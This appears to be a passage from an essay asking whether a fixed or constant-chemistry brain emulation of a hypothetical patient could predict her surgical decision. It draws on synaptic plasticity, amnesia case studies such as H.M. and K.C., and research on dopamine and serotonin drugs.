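Some changes keep the brain stable instead of recording anything. In a classic experiment that Zenke and Gerstner describe, researchers altered the chemistry around neurons in a dish that normally fired about five times a second. The neurons' firing rate changed, then returned to normal over the next 24 hours as each neuron multiplied the strength of all its incoming synapses by the same number, such as 0.78. This process, called synaptic scaling, preserves the ratios between synapses, so in principle it can lower a neuron's firing rate without erasing what the neuron has learned.

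A fixed emulation needs scaling less than a living brain does, because it does no learning that could upset the balance. It could still need scaling if its inputs changed. Ruth's brain receives pain signals from her spine all day, and a simulated body might send weaker ones or none. A living brain would probably adjust over a day or two, but the emulation's neurons would stay as they were on Monday, tuned to the signals from her original body.

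Sleep also changes synapses. In *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (2017), De Vivo and colleagues found that the contact area of synapses in two regions of the cortex was about 18% smaller in mice that had slept than in mice that had been awake. Neuroscientists also think that sleeping brains replay recent events, which makes some memories more durable. Ruth sleeps three times between the second surgeon's warning and Friday. Her emulation could go through the same stages of sleep, but it would wake each time with the synapses it had on Monday.

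The remaining changes are too slow to matter much for the operation. Most synaptic spines in an adult stay in place for months, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, and the branches of neurons also take months to grow or retract.

### A choice that goes wrong after three attempts

A small example shows how these omissions reach a decision. Suppose Ruth has two ways of easing her back when it flares up: a stretch (A) and a heat pad (B). On a scale where 1 is complete relief, she has learned to expect 0.6 from the stretch and 0.5 from the heat pad, so she does the stretch. On Tuesday something shifts in her spine and the stretch starts giving only 0.2. She updates what she expects from it with a standard learning rule:

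V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

V is the relief she expects, r is the relief she gets, and 0.1 is the learning rate. The difference r − V is the prediction error. Her expectation of the stretch goes like this:

- After the first attempt: 0.6 + 0.1(0.2 − 0.6) = 0.56
- After the second: 0.56 + 0.1(0.2 − 0.56) = 0.524
- After the third: 0.524 + 0.1(0.2 − 0.524) = 0.492

That is below 0.5, so at the fourth flare-up she reaches for the heat pad. If her back is bad, she might have all four flare-ups in one afternoon.

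Given the same body and the same flare-ups, the fixed emulation keeps a V of 0.6 for the stretch, so it does the stretch at every flare-up. Each time, it gets 0.3 less relief than the heat pad would have given. Over 100 flare-ups, Ruth's relief adds up to 49.1 and the emulation's to 20.

How soon the emulation's choices differ from Ruth's depends on how close her expectations for the two options were at first. After n attempts at the stretch, her expectation for it is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ. If she had expected only 0.3 from the heat pad, she would have needed 14 attempts to give up on the stretch, and the emulation would have matched her choices until then even though its expectations no longer matched hers. The number of attempts matters more than the number of days, so an emulation could agree with Ruth for years about something she never tries and disagree within a day about something she does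 every hour.

The spinal operation is unusual in this respect. Ruth is close to undecided, so a small change could alter her decision, but she can't learn about the operation by having it repeatedly. Most of what she learns during the week is information, which is easier to pass on.

### How far active memory and notes can go

At the second flare-up, if the emulation is still thinking about how little the stretch helped, it can deliberately choose the heat pad, even if its synapses make the stretch more likely. It can do this only while its activity carries that thought. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* mentions that a very demanding second task can wipe out short-term traces almost completely within a few seconds, so a phone call might be enough to make the emulation choose the stretch again.

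A written note lasts longer. "The stretch stopped working on Tuesday, use the heat pad" fully corrects this mistake, provided the emulation reads it. But the note may make the emulation less accurate at predicting Ruth. An emulation that writes down its first bad result and acts on it will switch after one attempt, whereas Ruth takes three. To match her, it would have to write down 0.56, then 0.524, then 0.492, which requires knowing that her learning rate is 0.1. People do not know their own learning rates, so Monday's Ruth could not have told it.

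Notes are also a poor record of anything Ruth would struggle to put into words, such as how far she trusts the second surgeon or how much worse the pain seems at night. And the emulation will check the notes only if Ruth already had that habit when she was scanned, or if somebody reminds it.

The other limit on the notes is their length. Suppose the emulation, or someone helping it, writes 500 words a day. After four days there are 2,000 words, which take eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. After a year there are 182,500 words, which take about twelve hours, and the emulation will have forgotten most of the beginning by the time it finishes. Running it faster would shorten the wait for everyone else, but the emulation would still spend twelve hours reading by its own clock. Somebody could summarise the notes, but they would then be deciding which parts of the year were important.

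These aids make a fixed emulation hard to detect in a short test. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a large battery of tests for comparing an emulation with the original person. It suggests running the first tests straight after the upload, because living as an upload could change someone's personality and goals. Early testing is sensible for checking the scan, but a fixed emulation also agrees with Ruth most closely at that point. In one proposed test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. A fixed emulation might pass because it only needs to keep the current rule in mind, much as it might get through an hour's talk with Ruth's sister.

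### When the chemistry stays constant

A constant-chemistry emulation has working synapses, but whether this makes it better placed than a fixed one depends on the level at which the programmers hold its dopamine. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error, r − V. The neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less than usual when it is worse. If that is right, M in the three-factor rule corresponds to r − V in Ruth's learning about the stretch, and an emulation with constant dopamine gets the same error signal whatever happens.

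If the programmers hold dopamine at exactly its usual level, M is zero and V stays at 0.6, so for this choice the emulation behaves like a fixed one. If they hold it slightly too high, equivalent to a constant error of +0.2, V rises by 0.02 at every attempt. After ten attempts the emulation expects 0.8 from a stretch that gives 0.2, and each further failure makes it expect more. If they hold it too low, V falls by 0.02 each time, and the emulation gives up on treatments that work.

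Not all learning depends on dopamine in this way. The emulation could probably still learn the second surgeon's figures, and it might be able to tell a nurse that the stretch was useless while feeling inclined to repeat it. Studying people whose illness or medication alters their dopamine would test this better than arithmetic.

Constant chemistry would also affect choices that involve no learning. How much Ruth wants a bowl of soup depends on when she last ate, which her brain detects partly through hormones and blood sugar. If those stayed at one level, the emulation would want the soup as much after dinner as before it. It would also be no more tired at midnight than at breakfast. Cortisol, a hormone involved in stress and alertness, normally peaks soon after waking and is lowest around midnight, but the emulation's cortisol would stay at Monday morning's level all week.

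Mood matters more for the operation. Ruth might refuse surgery on a night when she is exhausted and in pain, and agree to it after a good breakfast. An emulation that is always calm can represent her in only some of these states. A researcher could compare the two only on calm mornings, but Ruth has to decide in whatever state she is in on Friday.

An emulation with constant chemistry could differ from Ruth sooner than a fixed emulation with normal chemistry would. The second surgeon's warning would frighten the fixed emulation and affect its answers for the next hour, while the constant-chemistry emulation would stay calm. The difference might then narrow, since on Wednesday the constant-chemistry emulation would still remember the warning and the fixed one would not.

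If engineers left chemistry out of an emulation, it would probably be because they didn't know what each compound does, not to save computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's chemistry involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or more slowly. Simulating them would be easy compared with simulating the neurons. But neuroscientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators by 2008, and a model needs to specify what each one acts on and how strongly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still mostly leave neuromodulation out.

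### Why learning by the wrong rule can be worse than not learning

An approximate emulation could be a modest improvement on a fixed one. If it learned about the stretch at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would switch to the heat pad after six attempts, disagreeing with Ruth on three occasions before agreeing with her again. But this assumes that learning is stable, and Hebbian learning alone is not.

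The trouble is a feedback loop. When two neurons fire together, the synapse between them grows stronger, so they fire together more and strengthen it further. Zenke and Gerstner compare this to the shriek from a loudspeaker when the microphone is too close. *Models of Metaplasticity* says that the synapses often all grow to their maximum strength, and in other cases may all fall silent. Either outcome would erase whatever Ruth's synapses had recorded about her.

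Suppose the loop strengthens a synapse by 1% a minute. Its strength would double in about 70 minutes and, without a limit, grow more than a millionfold in a day. Real synapses would reach their maximum strength long before that.

Theorists usually prevent this by adding a term that pulls the synapse back. A well-known example is Oja's rule:

Δw = η(xy − y²w)

In this formula only, x is the firing rate of the sending neuron, not the whole brain's activity, and y is the firing rate of the receiving neuron. The first part, xy, is the Hebbian loop. The second part grows faster than the first as the receiving neuron becomes more active, so it always catches up. In the simplest case, with one input held at x = 1 and y equal to w, w stops growing when it reaches 1.

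The correction has to be quick. Zenke and colleagues simulated a network with a learning rule fitted to experiments, and its activity grew out of control unless the stabilising mechanism responded within seconds to minutes. Yet synaptic scaling, the best-studied stabilising mechanism in real neurons, takes hours to days. Zenke and Gerstner warn that the seconds-to-minutes limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but they think a factor of 100 is unlikely. They conclude that brains must also have faster stabilising processes. One candidate process weakens a neuron's other synapses when the neuron fires very rapidly.

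An engineer could therefore copy the learning rule and synaptic scaling accurately from published experiments and still produce an emulation that became unstable, perhaps within hours. Tests on the first morning might not reveal the problem. She could stabilize the emulation by forcing the strengths of each neuron's synapses to add up to the same total every second, as many models do. Ruth's brain presumably does something else, so a stable emulation might still learn the wrong things from her week, and its errors would be harder to notice.

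A fixed emulation avoids runaway synaptic change. *Unsupervised Learning of Persistent and Sequential Activity* describes older memory models that prevent it by changing the synapses only while the network is learning and holding them constant during recall. A fixed emulation is always in the recall phase, so its memories of Ruth's life before Monday stay intact however bad its answers become.

Learning can also make passing errors permanent. Linssen and Koene note that time steps that are too large can make simulated neurons fire in step when real ones would not. In a fixed emulation, the error ends when the neurons stop firing, but with spike-timing-dependent plasticity it can change the synapses lastingly. If a sending neuron should fire 5 milliseconds before the receiving one, but a timing error makes it fire 5 milliseconds after, a synapse that should have grown stronger grows weaker.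 Linssen and Koene suggest that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and that the operator might be liable for the harm. The risk of such damage is largest for emulations that learn.

For a decision a few days after the scan, a fixed emulation with good notes may therefore be a safer guide to what Ruth would choose than one with an untested learning rule. Over years, the emulation that learns is probably the safer guide if its learning rule is stable and roughly right, because the fixed emulation's notes become unmanageable.

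### How much people change anyway

An emulation of Ruth needs to agree with her only as often as she agrees with herself. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), Hey and Orme asked volunteers to choose between the same 100 pairs of gambles twice. People gave a different answer the second time to roughly a quarter of them. Their synapses had changed a little in the meantime, but it is more likely that many of the choices were close and people are inconsistent about close choices. On questions like these, even a perfect copy of Ruth would match her only about three-quarters of the time.

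People's attitudes to risk are more stable than their choices in individual gambles. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them after six months (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017). People's stated willingness to take risks was quite stable, as was how often they took real risks such as smoking, but their behaviour in laboratory games was much less stable. Josef and colleagues found that risk-taking propensity was moderately stable in a German survey that followed people for up to ten years, though people tended to become more cautious as they aged (*Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span*, 2016).

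Personality follows a similar pattern. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 longitudinal studies to estimate how closely people kept their rank on personality traits over about seven years. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody's rank changed. The correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at thirty and 0.74 between fifty and seventy. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that the more outgoing of two people has about a 77% chance of still being the more outgoing seven years later.

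Personality ratings correlate less over much longer gaps. In *Personality stability from age 14 to age 77 years* (2016), Harris and colleagues traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them at fourteen. Ratings of them at seventy-seven showed no significant correlation with the teachers' ratings on any of six characteristics. A more complicated analysis that allowed for the change of raters found some stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood. The sample was small, and a teacher may notice different things from a pensioner's friends, so the true correlation is probably higher than these results suggest.

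These studies give a rough forecast for a fixed emulation, because its character stays as Ruth's was on the day of the scan. If she and the emulation both took a personality test seven years later, its score should match her new score about as closely as her old score does. The match would be fairly good if she was sixty at the scan and poor if she was twenty.

Four days is very short on this scale, so Ruth's general caution on Friday should be nearly what it was on Monday. If the emulation has normal chemistry and has just read a good account of the second surgeon's warning, it might mispredict her only slightly more often than she would contradict herself if asked twice. But these figures are averages over people whose weeks were mostly uneventful. If the patient in the next bed has the same operation on Wednesday and dies, Ruth may be a more frightened person by the evening, and reading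 a line about it in the notes would not frighten her emulation in the same way.

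## Evidence from amnesia and from altered brain chemistry

Some people have lived for decades without forming new memories of their lives, and many more take drugs that change how they weigh risks and rewards. These are the closest human cases to an emulation that is fixed or has constant chemistry, and observers disagree about whether such people remain the same decision-makers. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient named Jimmie, who forgot events within minutes, as "stuck in a constantly changing, meaningless moment". Kwan (2015) quotes that description in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* and disputes it, arguing that people with amnesia make ordinary choices about the future.

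Drugs raise a similar disagreement. If a careful saver starts gambling after her doctor prescribes a new medicine, her family could say either that she has changed or that the medicine is making her do it. Her memories are intact, so she easily counts as the same person on the psychological view. But anyone who predicted her choices from her character before the prescription would get some of them badly wrong.

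### What H.M., K.C. and Clive Wearing kept

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old known in research as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. The operation took most of his hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. Until his death at 82, H.M. could follow a conversation but forgot it soon after his attention moved on. He kept his intelligence, his language and much of what he knew about his childhood. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, although each day he believed he had never done it before.

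K.C. was thirty when he had a motorcycle accident in 1981. Afterwards he could not recall a single event from his life, before or after the crash. Rosenbaum reports that he still knew most of the facts he had already learned about the world and himself. He knew that he had visited New Orleans and that his brother was dead. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he said that he didn't know and described his state of mind as "blank".

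Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost his memory to a viral infection in 1985. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* says that the infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus and left his general knowledge largely unaffected. He still played the piano, and he knew and loved his wife, whom he greeted as if they had been apart for years. In his diary he repeatedly wrote that he had just woken up for the first time, and he often crossed out the earlier entries. He recognised the handwriting as his own but would not accept that he had been conscious when he wrote them.

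Notes help a fixed emulation only if it believes them, and Wearing's diary suggests that it might not. An emulation that remembers Monday vividly and nothing later might reject a note saying that it agreed to the operation on Wednesday, even if it wrote the note itself. Wearing's illness did more than stop new memories, so an emulation might not react this way, but a test with written notes should check for it.

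Before his accident, K.C. was a rock-band roadie who drank and took risks on motorcycles. Afterwards he became calm and quiet. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, contrast him with Wearing, whose loud exclamations and dramatic gestures suggest poor impulse control. They say that nobody has documented an "amnesic" temperament. K.C. had widespread brain damage, so his new calmness might have little to do with his memory.

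When asked to describe himself, K.C. described the calm man he had become, not the daredevil he had been. His brain must have registered the change somehow, even though he could not recall any occasion when he had behaved calmly. A fixed emulation could not update its self-description in this way. If a change in its circumstances made it timid, it would still describe itself as Ruth would have on Monday. K.C.'s view of himself was out of date in other ways, however, and he consistently thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

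### K.C.'s choices about money

In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that K.C. valued a reward less the longer he had to wait for it, and that its value fell at a rate within the normal range. If he had lived only in the present, he should have cared much less than other people about money he would receive later.

Kwan's dissertation describes a larger version of the experiment, with K.C., five other people with amnesia and 20 healthy controls. On a computer, each person made 84 choices between a smaller sum now and either $100 or $2,000 after one of seven delays, ranging from a week to ten years. For each delayed sum and delay, the computer adjusted the immediate sum over six choices to find the amount that the person valued as much as the later one. The money was imaginary, but Kwan cites several studies in which people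 discounted real and imaginary money at similar rates.

Kwan compared people by plotting these immediate sums against the delay and measuring the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that waiting does not reduce a reward's value, and 0 means that the value falls as steeply as possible. K.C.'s area was above the controls' average by 0.02 standard deviations for the $100 reward and 0.34 for the $2,000 reward. The other five people were also within one standard deviation of the average for both rewards.

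The same people chose between a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. K.C. was slightly more cautious than the average control, scoring 0.39 standard deviations below the mean for a $250 prize and 0.08 below for a $2,000 prize. The biggest departure by anyone was 1.07 standard deviations. With only 20 controls, the study could have missed a modest effect, but K.C. was plainly not reckless.

Most of the patients could not explain their choices. One had a background in finance and said he estimated inflation and interest rates. K.C. and three others relied on a "gut feeling". K.C. couldn't picture spending the money, and when Kwan asked what he would do with it, he always supposed he would put it in the bank.

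K.C. also seemed sensitive to regret in a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. In a standard version, people choose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and most take the $3,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and most take the chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in one pair should prefer it in the other.

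One explanation is that people imagine how much they would regret turning down a certain prize and ending up with nothing. Craver, Cova and colleagues, in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, point out that people who cannot imagine their own futures should then be immune to the effect. But K.C. was as prone to it as the controls. He could say what regret was, though he could not think of anything he or anyone else regretted. Either regret does not explain the effect, or someone can be sensitive to regret without picturing it.

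These results are good evidence that people can keep their attitudes to time and risk without remembering their lives. But the computer showed both options every time, so K.C. did not have to remember anything from one choice to the next. He may have applied preferences he formed before 1981. A fixed emulation of Ruth could do the same, and it should weigh a stated risk much as she would have on Monday.

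Hippocampal damage does affect some choices of this kind. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, six people with amnesia and fourteen healthy people chose between familiar snacks. The people with amnesia took longer, and their choices were less consistent with how much they had said they liked each snack. Rats are another exception. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* reports that hippocampal damage makes them discount later rewards more steeply.

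Researchers also disagree about whether thinking about a particular future event makes people with amnesia more patient. Healthy people usually become more willing to wait for a reward if someone reminds them of something they expect to be doing when it arrives. Kwan found that most of her patients did too. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues also ask whether this effect requires detailed imagination. But *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* cites a later study in which people with amnesia tried to imagine spending the money and became no more patient. The tasks differed, and a familiar date may be easier to use than a scene the person has to invent.

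### Choices that depend on what happened last time

People with amnesia do much worse when they have to learn the value of each option from experience. The best-known test is the Iowa gambling task, in which the player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, cards from two of the decks pay $100 each, but occasional penalties turn this into a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. Cards from the other two pay only $50 each, but the player has a net gain of $250 for every ten. Someone who drew only from the good decks would therefore win $2,500, while someone who drew equally from all four would roughly break even.

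An early study, *Decision-making in amnesia*, tested whether people could learn to prefer the good decks without consciously remembering their earlier draws. Six participants with hippocampal damage did not develop the preference. But the researchers had left ten seconds between cards to measure sweating, and another patient had learned normally in a version without pauses. The pauses might have made the task too hard for anyone who forgets quickly.

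Gupta, Duff and colleagues tested this explanation in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, with five people who had profound amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Each played once with six seconds between cards and once with no delay. In both versions, the healthy controls gradually moved to the good decks and the people with amnesia did not. The sample was small, but the result counts against the idea that the pauses were to blame.

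*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that the players with amnesia had no preference for any deck, whereas people with damage low in the front of the brain tended to choose the high-risk ones. The skin of the players with amnesia also responded to wins and losses. A fixed emulation might behave much as these players did.

In *No evidence of risk taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues looked for impulsiveness, which could explain why people with amnesia gamble badly, and did not find it. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* suggests instead that they have difficulty combining many mixed wins and losses into one judgement about each deck. People with hippocampal amnesia can pass other complicated tests, including the kind of card-sorting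 test that Linssen and Koene propose for emulations.

Some researchers doubt that amnesia rules out this kind of learning. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) conclude from their review, *Emotion-based learning*, that people can learn complicated emotional preferences despite profound amnesia. The case of the patient who learned to play well supports their conclusion. But even if they are right, such learning must leave some trace in the brain, and a fixed emulation would form no new traces.

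Eating is a more everyday example. In *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?* (1998), Rozin, Dow and colleagues offered two men with severe amnesia a second lunch between ten and thirty minutes after the first. Both ate it, and they usually started a third. Their stomachs were full, but people apparently decide whether to have lunch partly by remembering whether they have had it. The men probably had much the same preferences as before but didn't know they had already eaten. A nurse could have told them that, but she could not easily have given them the feel for the decks that a healthy player gets from 100 cards.

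### Habits without memories

People with amnesia can still learn some things very slowly. In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) studied two men who had large lesions in the inner temporal lobes and could form no conscious memories. The men saw eight pairs of objects, one pair at a time, and had to pick the object in each pair that the researchers had designated as correct. Over many weeks, their scores rose to 95% and 100%, according to the researchers' university, UCSD. Guessing would give 50%.

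At the start of each session, the men could not describe the task or the objects. When asked how he knew which object to choose, one of them pointed to his head and said, "It's here, and somehow or another the hand goes for it." But the knowledge was very rigid. When the researchers put all sixteen objects on the table, the men could not sort the correct ones from the rest, as BioEd Online's *Humans learn without explicit thought* also reports. H.M. had earlier made little or no progress on a similar task, so the ability may need more practice than most experiments allow.

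One of the two men, known as E.P., had already learned a few facts in the same slow way. Bayley and Squire (2002), in *Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia*, showed him three-word sentences in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. By the end, he completed about 19% of them from memory and chose the right ending from two options 65% of the time. He was no more confident when he was right than when he was wrong. When the researchers replaced a word with a synonym, he did no better than before the training.

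Squire thinks that habit learning produces many of our preferences and dispositions, in people with and without amnesia. If so, people with amnesia may go on developing as decision-makers without knowing it. E.P., for example, could come to like one nurse and avoid another. But these experiments used objects and sentences rather than values, so Squire's claim goes further than his results.

Damage to the hippocampus also impairs some unconscious learning. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* reports that people with amnesia form basic habits normally. But *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* describes studies in which damage to the inner temporal lobes impaired the learning of complicated sequences, even when participants were not trying to remember them.

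### How far the comparison goes

A fixed emulation would lose far more of the brain's ability to change than any of these people did. In the three-part model, a damaged hippocampus stops some of the changes to the lasting settings w, but most other parts of the brain keep changing. H.M. got better at tracing the star because synapses elsewhere in his brain could still change. A fixed emulation would trace it as badly on the third day as on the first. After months of practice with the eight pairs of objects, it would still begin each session by guessing.

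People with amnesia have kept their jobs, friendships or tastes for years, but this is weak evidence that a fixed emulation could do so, because their brains were still adjusting to new rooms and ageing bodies. Although Craver and colleagues argue convincingly that K.C. was not stuck in time, a fixed emulation would be much closer to the condition Sacks described.

In other respects a fixed emulation would be better off than K.C., because it is undamaged. Ruth's emulation would have a complete hippocampus with Monday's settings, so it should remember her last holiday in detail. It could probably also imagine recovering from the operation, provided that imagining does not depend on lasting changes. K.C. could do neither. When he did badly at something, the cause might have been lost memories, an inability to form new ones, or damage elsewhere in his brain. Only the inability to form new memories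 applies to the emulation.

Transient global amnesia is a closer match for a short run. People with this condition suddenly stop forming new memories for some hours and then recover. During the attack they often ask the same question every few minutes, but they know who they are and can hold a sensible conversation. In *Syndromes of transient amnesia*, Hodges and Warlow (1990) proposed diagnostic criteria that include no loss of personal identity and recovery within 24 hours. If Ruth had such an attack on Thursday, her husband would be alarmed but would not wonder whether she was still his wife.

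He might well ask her to postpone any important decision until the attack was over. She could not think the operation over, since she would forget each objection before she had followed it up. That would be true even if she gave the same answer ten times, each time after hearing the second surgeon's figures, though the consistency would be reassuring. An attack also lasts less than a day, and most of the brain goes on changing throughout, so these cases are weak evidence about an emulation that runs for a year.

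### Dopamine drugs and gambling

People with Parkinson's disease lose many of the neurons that produce dopamine. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which stimulate some of the same receptors as dopamine. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub, Koester and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the odds were about 2.7 times as high for those on an agonist.

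Because the study assessed each patient only once, it could not establish that the drugs were responsible. Later work makes it much more likely that they were. Weintraub and colleagues (2013) found that symptoms of poor impulse control were about as common in 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication (18.5%) as in 143 healthy people (20.3%). *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) reports on 411 patients. Over five years, about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed an impulse control disorder, compared with 12% of those who never had. The disorders gradually went away in patients who stopped taking the drugs.

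A patient who starts gambling in this way may remember that she used to think casinos were a waste of money. Her memories, her family and most of her opinions are the same, so by Parfit's count of psychological connections she has barely changed. K.C., by contrast, lost nearly all his memories of events but still treated money much as other people do. For predicting a person's choices, getting the brain chemistry right may matter more than preserving memories of the past.

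An engineer could not predict a constant-chemistry emulation's behavior from its dopamine level alone. In the 2010 study, most patients on agonists did not develop a disorder, and smokers, younger patients and people with a family history of gambling problems were more likely to have one. The same chemical error could therefore be harmless in one person's emulation and ruinous in another's. The comparison between patients and emulations is also inexact, because patients taking an agonist still have some natural dopamine signals that rise and fall.

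The earlier arithmetic about the stretch and the heat pad implied that too much dopamine makes people slow to learn from bad results and too little makes them slow to learn from good ones. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) tested these patients and found this pattern in *By Carrot or by Stick*. The patients learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more often correct. On their medication they were better at choosing the symbols that had usually been right, and off it they were better at avoiding the ones that had usually been wrong.

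But Grogan and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce it. In *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease*, they tested 18 patients on and off medication, then ran two further experiments. Medication did not affect how well patients learned from good or bad results in any of them, but patients who had learned while off medication remembered less a day later. So dopamine may matter more for remembering what Ruth learns about the stretch than for how she weighs good and bad results, and an emulation with the wrong dopamine level might forget too much instead of becoming too hopeful.

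Small drug studies of patience have also held up badly. In these experiments, someone who takes a small sum now over a larger one later has a high discount rate. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting* says that a hyperbola describes the loss of value best. In its usual form,

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the reward, D is the delay and k is the discount rate. With k at 0.1 a year, $2,000 in five years is worth about $1,333 now. If a drug doubled k, it would be worth $1,000, and an offer of $1,200 today would change from one to refuse into one to accept.

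Pine, Shiner and colleagues (2010) reported in *Dopamine, Time, and Impulsivity in Humans* that levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, made healthy volunteers more likely to take the earlier reward, but they tested fewer than 15 people. Petzold and colleagues (2019) gave levodopa to 87 healthy adults and found no overall effect on impulsive choice (*Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*). Some effects depended on how impulsive people were to begin with, but several of these appeared only among the lighter half of the participants. The clinical evidence on gambling is much stronger than the laboratory evidence on patience, perhaps because patients take larger doses for months or years.

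### Serotonin, harm and personality

Raising someone's serotonin can apparently change her moral judgements within hours. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, gave healthy volunteers single doses of a placebo, the antidepressant citalopram and a second drug that acts mainly on noradrenaline, each on a different day. They then judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. On citalopram, which raises serotonin, they were more likely to call the harm forbidden, but only when it was emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man to his death. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where refusing would also have cost the other player money. The effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

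The study was small, and hypothetical dilemmas are a questionable guide to real conduct. A larger study by Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*, used real money and real electric shocks. On a placebo, people would give up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare a stranger. Citalopram raised these sums to about 60p and 73p. People who took levodopa would pay no more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. The citalopram result supports the idea that serotonin makes people more averse to harm, but the 2010 finding about dilemmas still needs a direct replication in a large sample.

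People on citalopram would pay about 70% more to avoid a shock to themselves, so a similar change in Ruth might well affect a close decision about surgery. We can't apply that percentage directly to her, since mild shocks in a laboratory are very different from chronic pain, and the drug might also make her more afraid of the operation. But if she had taken such a drug on Thursday and her emulation had not, the emulation could mispredict her on Friday even if its synapses had no faults.

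We would still regard the volunteers as the same people that afternoon. They had the same right to refuse the shocks as anyone else, and we would hold them to any agreement they made. This is a check on the argument from gambling, because a change in chemistry can make an earlier copy a worse predictor of someone without making her a different person.

Longer treatment may have deeper effects. In *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (2009), Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. In the placebo group, depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) fell by only 0.18, and extraversion hardly changed. Patients on paroxetine changed 6.8 times as much in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion as placebo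 patients whose depression had improved by the same amount.

The ratios are large partly because the placebo group changed so little. Patients also rated their own personalities, and someone who feels better may describe herself as a less anxious person. Matching patients for improvement in depression reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cognitive therapy also lowered neuroticism, although its advantage over the placebo could have been due to its effect on depression.

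Roberts, Luo and colleagues (2017) pooled 207 studies in *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* and found that people's traits changed by an average of about 0.37 standard deviations over roughly 24 weeks of treatment. Emotional stability changed most. Many of these studies had no placebo group, so they broadly support Tang's result but don't replicate it.

When such a drug changes a patient, it is not obvious which version of the patient an emulation should copy. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a woman he calls Tess, who became confident and sociable on Prozac. When she stopped taking it and her old troubles came back, she told him that she was not herself. An engineer who scanned her then and held her chemistry constant would have preserved a state she had disowned. Doctors once faced a similar problem when they asked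 a man whose mood depended on a brain stimulator to choose his own treatment.

A fixed emulation with normal chemistry could respond to paroxetine, at least at first, because the drug would still raise its serotonin. But antidepressants usually take weeks to work, and many researchers think this is because lasting changes have to build up in the brain. If they are right, a fixed emulation could take the drug for a year without getting much better. A constant-chemistry emulation could form the lasting changes, but the programmers would have to alter its serotonin by hand.

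### Whom relatives still recognise

Families seem to care more about morality than memory when judging whether a relative is still the same person, although philosophers since Locke have given memory a central place in identity. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people who had a relative with one of three degenerative diseases, asking about the patient's symptoms and how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory first. Frontotemporal dementia often spares memory in its early stages and makes people callous, dishonest or uninhibited. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys the control of movement.

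Relatives reported the greatest loss of identity in people with frontotemporal dementia, less in people with Alzheimer's disease, and the least in people with ALS. Strohminger and Nichols compared the symptoms and found that change in moral traits was by far the best predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person. Memory loss had no measurable effect once they controlled for the other symptoms.

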